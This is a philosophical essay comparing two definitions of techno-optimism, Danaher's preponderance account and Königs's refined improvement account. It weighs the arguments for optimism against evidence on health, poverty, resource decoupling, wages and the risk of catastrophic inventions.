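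Everyday usage supports Königs's definition. The textbook summary from Oxford University Press describes optimists as people who stress that humans are much better off than ever before, which is a comparison with the past. Freethink's *How to be a techno-optimist* recommends Danaher's paper to a popular audience but sums up the story of technology as "making our lives easier", which is also a claim about improvement. Even Danaher's opening pages introduce techno-optimism as the view that technology is the key to "a better world".

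In *Technological Remedies for Social Problems*, Sætra and Selinger (2024) redefined "techno-fix" and "techno-solutionism", which critics mostly use as insults. They wanted definitions that fit natural language, are clear, are easy to use consistently, and stay neutral on controversial moral questions. Judged by these criteria, Königs's definition of techno-optimism fits natural language better than Danaher's. Neither definition is very clear, since Danaher admits that "key role" is vague and Königs admits the same of his central term, "favourable". Both are neutral, because neither makes optimists foolish by definition.

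Königs next objects that the preponderance account doesn't fit optimism about single technologies. People who are optimistic about CRISPR, a technique for editing genes, expect it to do more good than harm, but they don't think it will make good outweigh evil overall. Königs calls it ad hoc to keep the preponderance account for technology as a whole and use a different one for single technologies.

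That seems too harsh. An investor can ask whether a company is profitable, which is a question about a threshold, and also whether each product adds to the profits. Nobody thinks it ad hoc to treat the company and its products differently. Danaher had in any case described optimism about CRISPR more modestly, as the belief that it will contribute to the good prevailing "at some relevant scale". That scale could be the life of one patient with sickle-cell disease, whom gene editing may free from years of severe pain.

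The objection Königs seems to care about most is practical. He says we want to know whether to be optimists because we want to know whether to unleash technological progress or to regulate, halt or even reverse it. To decide that, we need to know whether to expect technology to make things better or worse. In his view, whether the good then prevails is a philosophical question of little real-world relevance.

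### Three scenarios

Königs revises the improvement account because it ignores risk. People are rarely certain that a technology will make things better. They usually think that several outcomes are possible and that some are more likely than others. So he defines a techno-optimist as someone who believes that technology's "impact/probability distribution" is favourable. The distribution lists the possible outcomes, how good or bad each would be, and how likely each is. It is favourable if we should prefer the technology's arrival to the status quo. A pessimist believes that the distribution is unfavourable. Both definitions can apply to a single technology or to technology as a whole.

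Königs gives three examples of this refined improvement account:

1. A technology will certainly have a positive net impact. The distribution is favourable, and someone who believes this is an optimist about the technology.
2. A technology will very probably have a large positive impact, with a small chance of a negligible negative one. This is also favourable.
3. A technology has about an 80% chance of a positive impact and about a 20% chance of causing human extinction. This is unfavourable, so someone who believes it is a pessimist, although they think the technology will probably do good.

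To support the last verdict, Königs imagines someone saying that we can be optimistic about AI because there is "only a 20% chance of it destroying civilization". We would take this for a cynical joke. He does not say how small the risk of extinction would have to be before we should welcome superintelligent AI, and he notes that many distributions are much harder to judge than these three.

### Where the accounts disagree

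The two accounts agree about most people whom anyone would call techno-optimists. To see where they differ, suppose again that we can measure how much the good in the world outweighs the bad, with zero meaning that the two are equal.

| What the person believes | Preponderance account | Refined improvement account |
|---|---|---|
| Technology will certainly move the balance from −80 to −20 | Not an optimist | Optimist |
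| Technology will certainly move the balance from −1 to +1 | Optimist, but only just | Optimist, but only just |
| Technology will certainly move the balance from +30 to +90 | Unclear | Optimist |
| There is a 10% chance that technology will move the balance from −20 to +500, and otherwise it will change nothing | At most a weak optimist | Optimist |
| AI has an 80% chance of making the good prevail and a 20% chance of causing extinction | Optimist | Pessimist |

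The verdict on the world that improves from +30 to +90 is unclear. The good would prevail there without any technology, so it is hard to see how technology could play a key role in ensuring that it does. Danaher could say that technology ensures that the good prevails by a long way, which is how he describes the strong form.

Danaher has since discussed a real example of the view that technology makes a bad world less bad. Sorgner, the transhumanist who rejects optimism, calls himself a "positive pessimist". He thinks that life consists mostly of suffering, such as traffic jams, waiting rooms and meetings with colleagues, but that technology has greatly reduced extreme poverty and lengthened lives. Danaher objects in *In Praise of Objectivism, Optimism and Utopianism* that this isn't really techno-optimism. If technology only makes life better, he asks, "Better relative to what?", since a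 few more pleasant moments in a life of endless suffering seem a poor reason to call oneself an optimist.

Sorgner is not an optimist about life, but he can still be one about technology, just as a doctor can be optimistic about a painkiller without being optimistic about the patient. Danaher refers to Sorgner's "techno-optimism" while setting out the view, but then argues that the label doesn't fit. Königs would have no difficulty calling Sorgner a techno-optimist. Sorgner later replied to Danaher and four other critics in *Smear Gel Paper for a Contingent Marble Sculpture*.

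The preponderance account also implies that Sorgner is neither a techno-optimist nor a techno-pessimist. Techno-pessimism, as the reverse of Danaher's techno-optimism, would be the view that technology plays a key role in ensuring that the bad prevails, but Sorgner thinks that the bad prevails in spite of technology.

### The 80/20 believer

The last row of the table needs more argument because it is an inference from the two papers, and neither philosopher draws it. Danaher wrote before Königs published the scenario, and Königs never applies it to the preponderance account.

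Danaher's argument for techno-optimism begins with the premise that we should be techno-optimists if the good probably prevails, or probably will, and technology is probably a large part of the reason. The engineer who gives AI an 80% chance of doing good and a 20% chance of causing extinction can meet both conditions. A positive impact is not quite the same as the good prevailing, so we have to add that the benefits would be large enough for the good to prevail and that AI would be what secured it. The engineer then gives each condition a probability of 80%, which is "more likely than not" in Danaher's table, the moderate level of certainty.

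The problem with "probably" is that it covers how likely the good outcome is but not how terrible the other outcome would be. The engineer's classification would be the same if the other outcome were a mild disappointment instead of extinction.

Danaher could reply in two ways. He could insist on near-certainty, but then hardly anyone who is honest about the future would be a techno-optimist, and he included "probably" because he wanted some humility about what we can know. A better reply is that a one in five risk of extinction is itself a very bad fact about a world, so it belongs among the facts we evaluate. The good might then not prevail even if the disaster never happens. This seems reasonable, but to decide how bad the risk is, we have to weigh the disaster by its probability. That is Königs's method, so Danaher would be defending his account by adopting half of Königs's.

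Königs says that his account is less demanding than Danaher's because it does not require the good to prevail. This is true of the world that improves from −80 to −20, but in the engineer's case Königs's account is more demanding.

### Is there a natural threshold?

Danaher's case against "substantial" improvement depends on zero being a less arbitrary threshold than ten or a hundred times better. In principle it is less arbitrary, because if we could add up all the goods and bads in the same unit, nobody would have to choose the point at which they balance.

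In practice, we cannot work out whether the good in the world outweighs the bad, but we can often recognise an improvement without knowing the total. When a vaccine prevents a million deaths, we don't need to weigh the toothache, friendship and loneliness that it leaves unchanged. To judge whether the good prevails, we have to weigh all of them. Danaher answers that any account of optimism will face a similar measurement problem. That is true whenever an invention brings losses as well as gains, but weighing those changes is much easier than weighing everything good and bad in the world.

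The best evidence that the good prevails today comes from surveys. Danaher notes that most people around the world say they are happy and satisfied with their lives, and he thinks they are better judges of their own lives than Schopenhauer is. That is fair, but surveys leave out everyone who cannot answer them, including the more than 80 billion land animals that people kill for food each year. Two people with the same beliefs about human lives could disagree about whether the good prevails because only one of them counts animals.

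Danaher is also inconsistent about the threshold for techno-optimism. The article on Sorgner explains "the good prevails" as there being "more good stuff than bad stuff", but it also says that a techno-optimist must believe it is possible to overcome the majority of suffering. These tests can give different results. If there are 30 units of good and 100 of suffering, and technology removes 60 units of suffering, most of the suffering is gone, but the remaining 40 units still exceed the 30 units of good.

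In his dissertation *On Pessimism*, Prescott (2012) draws the line differently, saying that pessimists believe they live in a world that is not good enough. A society in which nine people in ten live happily off the labour of the tenth, a slave, may well contain more good than bad, but few of us would call it good enough. Prescott also denies that "the bad prevails" just means that there is more bad than good. For him it includes a story in which the past and present explain why we should expect the bad to win. Danaher adopts the word "prevails" but does not include such a story in its meaning.

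Danaher says only that the good should prevail over some relevant period, so whether a view counts as optimistic can depend on the period chosen. Boden warned against calling the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer an optimist without qualification, because he sometimes seemed to think that society would reach a happy equilibrium, fall apart and start again, for ever. Whether the good prevails in such a history depends on whether one looks at the peaks or at the whole.

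Some philosophers doubt that goods and bads can be added up. Roger Crisp argues in *Pessimism about the future* that there may be things so bad, such as agonising torture, that no amount of good can compensate for them. If so, the good cannot prevail while anyone is in that much pain. Yet someone who agrees with Crisp could be delighted by anaesthetics, which have spared many people from agony. This person is a keen techno-optimist on the improvement account but isn't one at all on the preponderance account.

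Zero is a natural threshold only for someone who has already decided who counts, over what period, and whether every evil can be outweighed. Those decisions leave Danaher with about as much choice as someone who has to define "substantial".

### Belief or preference?

Königs's account has a different weakness. He explains "favourable" by saying that we should prefer the technology's arrival to the status quo, which can make techno-optimism look like support for a policy rather than a belief about the world.

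On Königs's account, optimism is a belief about what we should prefer. A typesetter who lost a job to computers can believe that the world was right to welcome them and still wish they had never come. People who agree on all the facts may still disagree about what we should prefer. Suppose an operation has an 80% chance of a complete cure and a 20% chance of death. A patient with a sore knee will refuse it, while a patient who would otherwise die within a month will accept, even though they agree on the odds. Königs would call the first patient a pessimist about having the operation and the second an optimist.

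In English, being optimistic *that* something will happen mainly means thinking it likely, while being optimistic *about* something is looser and also involves what is at stake. Königs's cynical joke depends on the word "about". If the same person had said "I'm optimistic that AI won't destroy civilisation", we might find them complacent, but we wouldn't think they were joking.

A drawback of Königs's definition is that the label is less informative about what a person expects. A "pessimist about AI" might think that disaster is nearly certain, or that it is unlikely but too terrible to risk. Königs accepts that judging whether a distribution is favourable adds moral uncertainty to the factual uncertainty. Danaher's account also requires moral judgments, to tell good outcomes from bad, but it doesn't require a view about how much risk is acceptable.

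Judging a technology "favourable" also does not settle policy. Suppose that releasing a new technology today carries a one in a thousand chance of a serious accident, and that five years of testing would cut this to one in ten thousand. Releasing it today may be better than never having it, and waiting may be better still. An optimist in Königs's sense could then support a five-year ban. But Königs said that we ask about optimism to find out whether to unleash technology or restrain it. To answer that, we would have to compare all the available policies with each other, not just with the status quo.

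"Status quo" could mean the world as it is now or as it would become without the technology. Suppose the world's balance of good over bad is 50 today, and in twenty years will be 60 without some technology and 55 with it. The technology would leave the world better than it is now but worse than it would otherwise have been. If the definition is to guide decisions, "status quo" has to have the second meaning, and we should be pessimists about this technology. Königs doesn't say this explicitly, and he writes mainly about technologies that don't exist yet. Ploughs and antibiotics are already part of the status quo, so to apply his test to Pinker's kind of optimism, we have to imagine a history without them and ask whether we should prefer it to our own.

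Königs could easily fix these problems, and he doesn't claim that his definition is the only legitimate one. It is the better one for most purposes, because most decisions about technology concern changes and risks.

### What extinction does to the argument

Danaher's question of whether the good prevails still matters in one case. Königs says the answer seems irrelevant to whether we should prefer a technology's arrival. He is right about vaccines and ploughs, because a change from −80 to −20 is worth having, and so is a change from +20 to +80.

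Extinction is different, because it removes the good and the bad together. If nothing that can feel survives, the balance from then on is zero, which is an enormous loss if the balance was +50 but, by a simple sum, a gain if it was −50. The 80/20 scenario is easy to judge only because nearly everyone who reads it already believes that life is worth continuing. *Pessimism about the future* uses "optimist" for people who believe that the extinction of sentient life would be bad overall, and argues that pessimism is no less reasonable.

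Someone who accepts that argument can still reject the 80/20 technology, because most people want to go on living and it would be gravely wrong to gamble with their lives without asking them. This objection concerns rights and consent, which are not in Königs's list of impacts and probabilities unless someone adds them. Anyone who rejects the gamble because of what the world would lose has to claim, as Danaher's optimist does, that the future would contain more good than bad.

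## Does the record so far support techno-optimism?

Danaher sets out a template for any argument in favour of techno-optimism. Three of its parts come from Boden, who thought a rational optimist needs a statement of the facts, a list of values, and a judgment that the facts are good by those values. Danaher adds a premise about technology. Pinker's case in *Enlightenment Now* fits the template roughly like this:

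1. We should be techno-optimists if the good probably prevails over the bad, now or in the future, and technology is probably a large part of the reason.
2. **Facts:** people live longer, lose fewer children, catch fewer infectious diseases, earn more and have more rights than people did 250 to 300 years ago.
3. **Values:** long life, health, wealth, equal rights, democracy, happiness and a clean environment are good.
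4. **Evaluation:** given these facts and values, the good probably prevails.
5. **Technology:** inventions in farming, medicine and energy probably play a key role in this.
6. Therefore, we should be techno-optimists.

The opening premise follows from Danaher's definition, so critics mostly attack the facts, values, evaluation and technology premises.

Pinker did not write with this template in mind, and his case fits its evaluation premise badly because nearly all his facts are comparisons with the past. Around 1800, roughly four children in ten died before their fifth birthday, and now fewer than one in twenty-five do. That is an enormous improvement, but it doesn't prove that the good outweighs the bad, so anyone who uses Danaher's definition needs a further argument. On Königs's account, the comparison is nearly enough, but it must also be true that things would not have improved just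 as much without the technology.

### The latest figures

Pinker (2018) said in a talk, *A New Enlightenment*, that most of what people care about had been getting drastically better, with climate as the exception. His three best-known measures, life expectancy, child mortality and extreme poverty, are all far better than in 1950, but progress on each has slowed or stalled in recent years.

Global life expectancy was about 46 years in 1950 and is nearly 74 in 2026, according to the United Nations data in Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026). It fell by about 3.8 years between 1958 and 1960, when China's Great Leap Forward, a forced drive to industrialise, ended in famine. The Covid-19 pandemic caused another fall. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, about three times the number of Covid deaths that countries reported.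 By 2023 life expectancy had recovered to 73.3 years, just below its 2019 level of 73.4, according to Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026). Years lived in good health have recovered more slowly.

The death rate of children under five has fallen by about 60% since 1990, but UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026) reports that 4.9 million still died in 2024. The rate fell by 3.9% a year from 2000 to 2015 but has fallen by only 1.5% a year since. At the present pace it would take about 46 years to halve, compared with about 18 at the earlier pace.

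The World Bank (2026) counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3.00 a day, adjusted for prices in each country. In 2024, 824 million people, or 10.1% of the world, were extremely poor, and the bank projects 9.8% for 2026. The World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon* puts the share in 1950 at about 60%, though the early figures are rough because few countries ran surveys. The number of extremely poor people in China fell from a billion in 1990 to almost none by 2015. Excluding China and India, the improvement since 1990 is much smaller.

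Extreme poverty may also increase again. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, calculates that if every country stays on its present path, the global rate will rise to around 15% by 2050. This is partly because the populations of poor countries are growing about five times as fast as those of other countries, so the global rate can rise even while it falls in every country. A broader United Nations poverty index, which also counts problems such as missed schooling and lack of clean water, rose this year for the first time since its creation in 2010. By that measure, 1.2 billion people are now poor (The Straits Times, *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation*, 2026).

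None of this cancels the gains. At the 1990 death rate, more than 12 million young children would have died in 2024. But anyone projecting the trends forward has to choose between the rate of change over the last seventy-five years and the rate over the last ten.

### Did technology cause the gains?

Technology and living standards improved over the same period, but this doesn't prove that one caused the other. The evidence of causation is strongest for child survival, because researchers have tested some of the technologies in experiments. In several African trials, researchers gave insecticide-treated bed nets to randomly chosen communities and not to others. The nets cut child deaths from all causes by about 17%, according to a 2018 Cochrane review of such trials.

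Vaccines have had a larger effect. In *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* (2024), Andrew Shattock and colleagues estimated that the vaccination programmes the World Health Organization began coordinating in 1974 had prevented 154 million deaths and accounted for about 40% of the worldwide fall in infant mortality. These figures depend on a model of what would have happened without the programmes, but even if they are much too high, vaccines have still saved many lives.

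The demographer Samuel Preston concluded in *The Changing Relation between Mortality and Level of Economic Development* (1975) that rising income explained only 10 to 25% of the gain in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. He plotted countries' life expectancy against their income in different decades. People in richer countries lived longer in every decade, but a country with a given income in the 1960s had a longer life expectancy than a country with the same income in the 1930s. Most of the rest of the gain probably came from medicines, insecticides and knowledge of hygiene that poor countries could adopt without first becoming rich.

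Other attributions are less certain. In *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances* (2005), David Cutler and Grant Miller credited filtered and chlorinated water with nearly half of the fall in deaths in large American cities between 1900 and 1936. Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees (2022) reexamined the question with data from more cities and found that clean water had contributed little.

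Technology's role in reducing poverty is harder to isolate. *Two Blades of Grass* (2021), by Douglas Gollin, Casper Hansen and Asger Wingender, estimates that introducing high-yielding varieties of wheat, rice and other crops ten years later would have cut 2010 income per person in developing countries by 17%. But in China, the biggest success, much of the early improvement came from a government reform that, from 1978, let families farm their own plots and sell what they grew beyond a quota. Justin Yifu Lin (1992) attributed about half of the growth in farm output up to 1984 to this reform.

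This is enough for the technology premise, which requires a key role and not the only one.

### Does the values critique succeed?

In what Danaher calls the values critique, critics grant that the optimist's facts may be right but argue that they concern the wrong things, or things that come at the expense of something more important. Someone who thinks a simple life is best, for example, will not be impressed by higher incomes and a wider choice of consumer goods.

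Danaher's reply is "pluralistic overwhelm", in which the optimist picks many values and argues that life is getting better by all of them. Danaher thinks this forces the critic either to accept optimism or to deny that anything is valuable.

The reply works very well against a critic who accepts the optimist's list but disagrees about the weights. If every item on the list improves, the total improves whatever the weights, as long as none is negative. The optimist therefore doesn't have to decide how much longer lives matter compared with free elections.

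This reasoning stops working when one item gets worse, because the verdict can then depend on how the items are weighted. Suppose ten items each improve by 5 points and an eleventh falls by 10. With equal weights, the total rises by 40. If the eleventh item has six times the weight of each of the others, the total falls by 10. Danaher's critic therefore has a third option, which is to name a value that outweighs the rest.

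Several measures of progress have worsened, at least recently. Pinker already treated climate as an exception to the general improvement. *Is the world getting better or worse?* (Pinker, 2018) counted war among the things that had improved over thirty years, but the Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded 61 conflicts involving a state in 2024, the most since its series begins in 1946. The V-Dem Institute, which rates countries' political systems, estimated that 72% of people lived under autocracies that year, the highest share since 1978.

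The list leaves out animals. World meat production has grown about fivefold since 1961, mostly through factory farming, so a critic who takes animal welfare into account could think the past sixty years have been the worst in history.

Three of the entries on Pinker's list are also largely one achievement. Vaccines reduce infectious disease, which reduces child deaths, which raises life expectancy, because statisticians calculate it from the death rates at each age.

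Still, the critic has to name a harm large enough to outweigh the fall in the child death rate since 1990, which now saves about seven million young children a year. The suffering of tens of billions of animals might outweigh it, and so might a serious risk of human extinction, but an excess of consumer goods could not.

### Are we on a treadmill?

According to the treadmill critique, people get used to whatever they have. Schopenhauer thought that as soon as we satisfy one desire we move on to another, and so are never content. In *The Sceptical Optimist* (2015), the philosopher Nicholas Agar applies a similar idea to technological progress. People who grow up with a technology treat it as normal and set their hopes accordingly. Few of us, for example, feel happier each day because surgeons use anaesthetics. If each generation adapts like this, better technology won't make later generations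 much happier than earlier ones.

The most famous evidence for adaptation is *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They interviewed 22 lottery winners, 22 of their neighbours and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their happiness at 4.0, the neighbours at 3.8 and the accident victims at 3.0. The accident victims were clearly less happy than the neighbours, and 22 winners are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from winning, so the study does not prove that people adapt to everything, though it is often cited as proof.

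In a much larger study, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after their wins. Those who had won more were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect didn't fade. The effect on day-to-day happiness was smaller.

These studies compare individuals, though. A lottery winner gets richer while the neighbours do not, whereas technology makes whole societies richer. In *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (1974), the economist Richard Easterlin found that rich Americans were happier than poor ones but Americans as a whole had not become happier as the country grew richer. This is what one would expect if people judge their income by comparing it with other people's.

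Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed this "Easterlin paradox" in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008). They found that people in richer countries are more satisfied, and that satisfaction usually rises as countries grow, though the United States is an exception. In their data, each doubling of income adds about the same amount of satisfaction, so an extra $3 a day does about as much for someone who lives on $3 as an extra $300 does for someone who lives on $300. Easterlin replied that the link between growth and satisfaction disappears over periods longer than about ten years.

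China's record is hard for Easterlin's critics to explain. Easterlin and colleagues reported in *China's life satisfaction, 1990–2010* (2012) that consumption per person rose at least fourfold over those twenty years, while life satisfaction fell for about a decade and then only partly recovered. They attributed the decline more to mass unemployment and the loss of guaranteed jobs and health care than to adaptation. If they are right, China's experience supports the view that growth isn't enough to raise life satisfaction, but it is weaker evidence that people adapt to higher consumption.

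Survey answers are also hard to compare over time, because people who rate their lives from 0 to 10 have to decide what a 10 would be. If someone in 1950 imagined a 10 as a house with a refrigerator and their grandchild imagines something much grander, both could answer 7 even though the grandchild's life feels better. A flat line on the chart could therefore mean that happiness has not changed or that people now expect more of a 10. Recent figures on mental health are less ambiguous but not encouraging. Global Issues reports that between 2019 and 2023 the rate of healthy life lost rose by nearly 45% for anxiety disorders and about 20% for depression, although the pandemic may explain much of this.

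Danaher's main reply is that most values are not subject to the hedonic treadmill. Someone who lives to 150 is better off than someone who dies at 70, even if both feel equally cheerful day to day. Danaher notes that Agar more or less agrees, and that happiness and satisfaction may be the only values that adaptation affects. Danaher also mentions David Pearce, a transhumanist who wants to use biotechnology to raise the level of happiness to which people return, but this is a hope for the future and so cannot support an argument from the record so far.

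The reply about long life works even for someone who cares only about happiness. If people's average happiness stays about the same over time, 74 years of life contain about 60% more happiness than 46 years. Parents whose children survive are also spared a grief that many never get over.

Even complete adaptation would be compatible with the evaluation premise, because if people always return to a moderately happy level, the good can prevail in every century. But technology would not be the reason, so the technology premise would fail. Danaher lists the treadmill as an objection to the values and evaluation premises, but it is a stronger objection to the technology premise.

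### From drinks cans to carbon

The first aluminium drinks cans, in the 1950s, weighed 85 grams. By 2011 a can weighed 12.75 grams, because engineers used computers to design thinner walls that were just as strong. Danaher takes the example from *More from Less* (2019), where Andrew McAfee uses it to argue against the unsustainability critique, the view that technological growth uses up finite resources and must eventually reverse.

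The new aluminium can weighs 12.75 grams, 85% less than the old 85-gram can. At that weight, the world uses less aluminium for cans only if people use fewer than about 6.7 times as many cans as before. They use vastly more than that, so the total has risen.

Economists call it *relative* decoupling when resource use grows more slowly than the economy, and *absolute* decoupling when resource use falls while the economy grows. If output grows by 3% a year and the resources needed for each unit of output fall by 2%, total use still rises by about 1% a year. Total use falls only if efficiency improves faster than output grows.

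Relative decoupling is common but absolute decoupling is rare, according to a review of 835 studies by Helmut Haberl and colleagues (2020). Worldwide, people extracted about 30 billion tonnes of materials in 1970 and 106 billion in 2024, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Global Resources Outlook 2024*. The world economy grew about fivefold in that time, so each dollar of output now needs less material, but total extraction has more than tripled. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record of about 38 billion tonnes in 2025.

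Some countries have cut their carbon emissions while their economies grew, which is called absolute decoupling. Britain's emissions in 2023 were about half those of 1990, while its economy had grown by about 80%. Part of the fall happened because factories moved abroad, but British emissions have also fallen when those from producing imported goods are included. Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel, in *Is green growth happening?* (2023), found eleven rich countries whose emissions fell between 2013 and 2019 while their economies grew, even after counting imports. They calculated that at that pace these countries would need more than 220 years on average to cut emissions by 95%.

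That number fairly describes those six years, but it is a poor forecast of later ones. The price of solar panels fell by about 90% during the 2010s, and many of the solar farms, batteries and electric cars that the fall made affordable were built after 2019.

Governments have got much faster results by limiting the total, which no law has ever done for drinks cans. American power plants now emit over 90% less sulphur dioxide than in 1990, although they generate more electricity. They installed scrubbers and used cleaner fuel because a 1990 law capped the industry's total emissions.

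Danaher gives the optimist three replies to the unsustainability critique. Technology could support an economy that doesn't grow, growth could depend on ideas instead of any particular resource, and people could use the resources of other planets. The reply about ideas is the most useful. Ideas may let people get more value from each unit of energy, but energy use cannot keep growing on this planet for nearly as long as the optimists' story requires. If it grew by 2.3% a year, it would multiply by about ten every century. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts, so in about four hundred years it would need all of the roughly 174,000 terawatts of sunlight that reach the Earth. Energy use can still grow for long enough to give everyone alive a comfortable life.

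### The bet on five metals

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet on whether resources were running out. Ehrlich had predicted mass famine in *The Population Bomb* (1968), while Simon thought that human ingenuity would make resources more plentiful. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if they cost less.

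The world's population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, but the inflation-adjusted prices of all five metals fell. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Simon was partly lucky. Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski reran the bet over the ten-year periods of the previous century in *Luck or Skill?* (2010) and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy replied in *Luck or Insight?* (2020) that Simon would have won most of them if prices were measured in hours of work. Both results can be right because wages have generally grown faster than inflation, so a metal can become more expensive in inflation-adjusted dollars while a worker needs less time to earn the money for it. Working time is the better measure of what people can afford, but the inflation-adjusted price is better for judging whether the metal itself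 is getting harder to obtain.

Neither measure covers damage that nobody pays for. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on fifteen trends, including global temperature and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy. He would have won a bet on welfare but lost on temperature and carbon dioxide. Pinker sees the record in roughly the same way.

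(There is also a cosmic version of the unsustainability critique. The energy available for useful work always decreases, so the universe will eventually become cold and lifeless. Danaher mentions Dan Weijers's speculation that advanced technology might let life escape into new parts of the universe, but admits that this offers only a bare possibility. A simpler answer is that a good thing can be worth having even if it ends, especially if it ends trillions of years from now.)

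### Machines are not enough

Danaher accepts the insufficiency critique, that material technology alone is not a sufficient reason for optimism. In response, he describes three systems that a society needs if it wants a good future:

- a system for generating ideas and exchanging them
- a system for selecting the ideas most likely to do good
- a system for translating the chosen ideas into things that change how people live

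Penicillin needed a discovery, medical research and mass production. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but he could not purify the active substance and mostly moved on to other work. A decade later, a team at Oxford took it up and showed that it cured infected mice, then patients. It reached large numbers of people only after the American government and drug companies learned to make it in huge tanks during the Second World War.

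Danaher thinks selection is the weak point. Markets select profitable ideas, democracies select ideas the majority likes, scientists select ideas that survive testing and peer judgment, and regulators select ideas that comply with the rules. None of these selects directly for ideas that make the good prevail. In the 1920s the market selected leaded petrol, which stopped engines from knocking. Doctors warned at the time that lead was a poison, but the last country to sell it in petrol for cars stopped only in 2021.

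In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson document a similar problem with wages and criticise the belief that higher productivity automatically raises workers' pay. If a machine lets two workers make the 100 shirts a day that used to take ten, output per worker rises from 10 to 50, but the employer has no reason to hire anyone, and eight people are looking for work. Pay tends to rise when new technology also creates new tasks for people, and when workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains.

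British workers gained little from the first decades of industrialisation. Robert Allen estimated in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the change partly to technologies such as railways, which created many new kinds of work, and partly to trade unions and the extension of the vote.

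England's population roughly doubled between 1780 and 1840. In earlier centuries, growth of that kind had usually pushed wages down, so optimists can reasonably argue that a 12% rise may have been better than what would have happened without the machines. That argument applies to the average wage, however, and handloom weavers' pay fell by more than half after 1806.

The cotton gin is a worse case. Eli Whitney's 1793 machine separated cotton fibre from seeds so quickly that cotton became hugely profitable across the American South. Productivity rose, but planters responded by expanding slavery, and life got worse for the people who did the work. The number of enslaved people in the United States grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860.

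Present-day figures also support the insufficiency critique. By UNICEF's figures, a child in sub-Saharan Africa is 19 times as likely to die before the age of five as a child in Australia or New Zealand, and the vaccines and antibiotics that protect the Australian child are decades old. On current trends, 27.3 million young children will die between 2025 and 2030. Saving most of them would require no new inventions, since 17.4 million would live if every country had the average death rate of rich countries.

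Mahler finds a similar pattern in poverty. Forty-three countries are not on course to get extreme poverty down to 10% by 2050, and 33 of them suffer from conflict, poor economic management or high corruption.

The World Bank reports in *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* that global consumption has risen by 70% since 1990, but people in extreme poverty have seen little improvement. This is less damning than it sounds, because anyone whose spending rises above $3 a day leaves the group, so the average for those who remain can hardly rise much, however many people escape.

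If a vaccine saves nobody without a health service, and the health service can't prevent measles without the vaccine, then removing either would remove the whole gain. The credit therefore can't be divided into percentages for technology and institutions. Danaher concludes that both are necessary and neither is sufficient. This rules out strong techno-optimism, which holds that technology is enough by itself, but not the moderate kind.

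### An urn of inventions

Danaher's remaining critique is that optimism about the future is irrational because nobody can predict technology. This does not affect a judgment about the present, but many people want the record to justify a forecast. For example, in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a Cato Institute commentary, Schlott (2026) appeals to history as a reminder that technology makes lives better.

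History is a good guide to frequent, reversible harms. People have had thousands of chances to see what happens when a new machine destroys jobs or pollutes a river, and societies have usually adjusted. But that record is weak evidence about the risk of a rare, irreversible disaster.

For example, nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 3.6% every year since then, there would still have been a one in twenty chance of getting through those 81 years without one, so the record can't confidently rule that risk out. At the same yearly risk, the chance of getting through the next hundred years without a nuclear war would be only about 2.5%. The true risk may be far lower, but we would have to study the weapons and the people who control them to learn that.

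Extinction is harder still to judge from experience. Every society that looks back at its own history will find that it has not gone extinct, whether the risk was tiny or it was very lucky. (Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens survival as evidence of safety.)

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are harmful or mixed, and a black one by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. So far people have drawn many white balls and some grey ones, but no black ones. Bostrom thinks we have avoided a black ball mostly by luck, because we have no way of putting a ball back.

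His main example is an alternative history of the atom bomb. A real bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which take a large industrial effort to produce. Nobody knew this until physicists worked it out. If anyone could have made a bomb by passing electricity through metal between two sheets of glass, a few angry people could have destroyed any city, and nobody could have made everyone forget the recipe.

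If we start by treating every possible share of black balls in the urn as equally likely, a long safe record gives only about even odds that an equally long run of future draws will be safe. For example, after 1,000 draws with no black ball, the chance that the next 1,000 will also contain none is 1,001 in 2,001.

The assumption about shares is probably too pessimistic, since it initially treats an urn full of black balls and one with hardly any as equally likely. The urn is also an imperfect model of invention, because researchers can often see that one line of work is more dangerous than another, and some inventions make others less dangerous, as a vaccine factory does with a new virus. But later inventions tend to be more powerful than earlier ones, so a thousand safe draws that include the plough and the bicycle may be poor evidence about engineered viruses.

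Ashcroft, in *Techno-optimists will doom us all*, recalls that Hannah Arendt, Lewis Mumford and other Cold War thinkers expected the modern faith in technological progress to end in catastrophe. They did not say that every decade would be bad, so the decades since have not proved them wrong. Pinker's graphs could look the same if these thinkers are right and the catastrophe has not happened yet.

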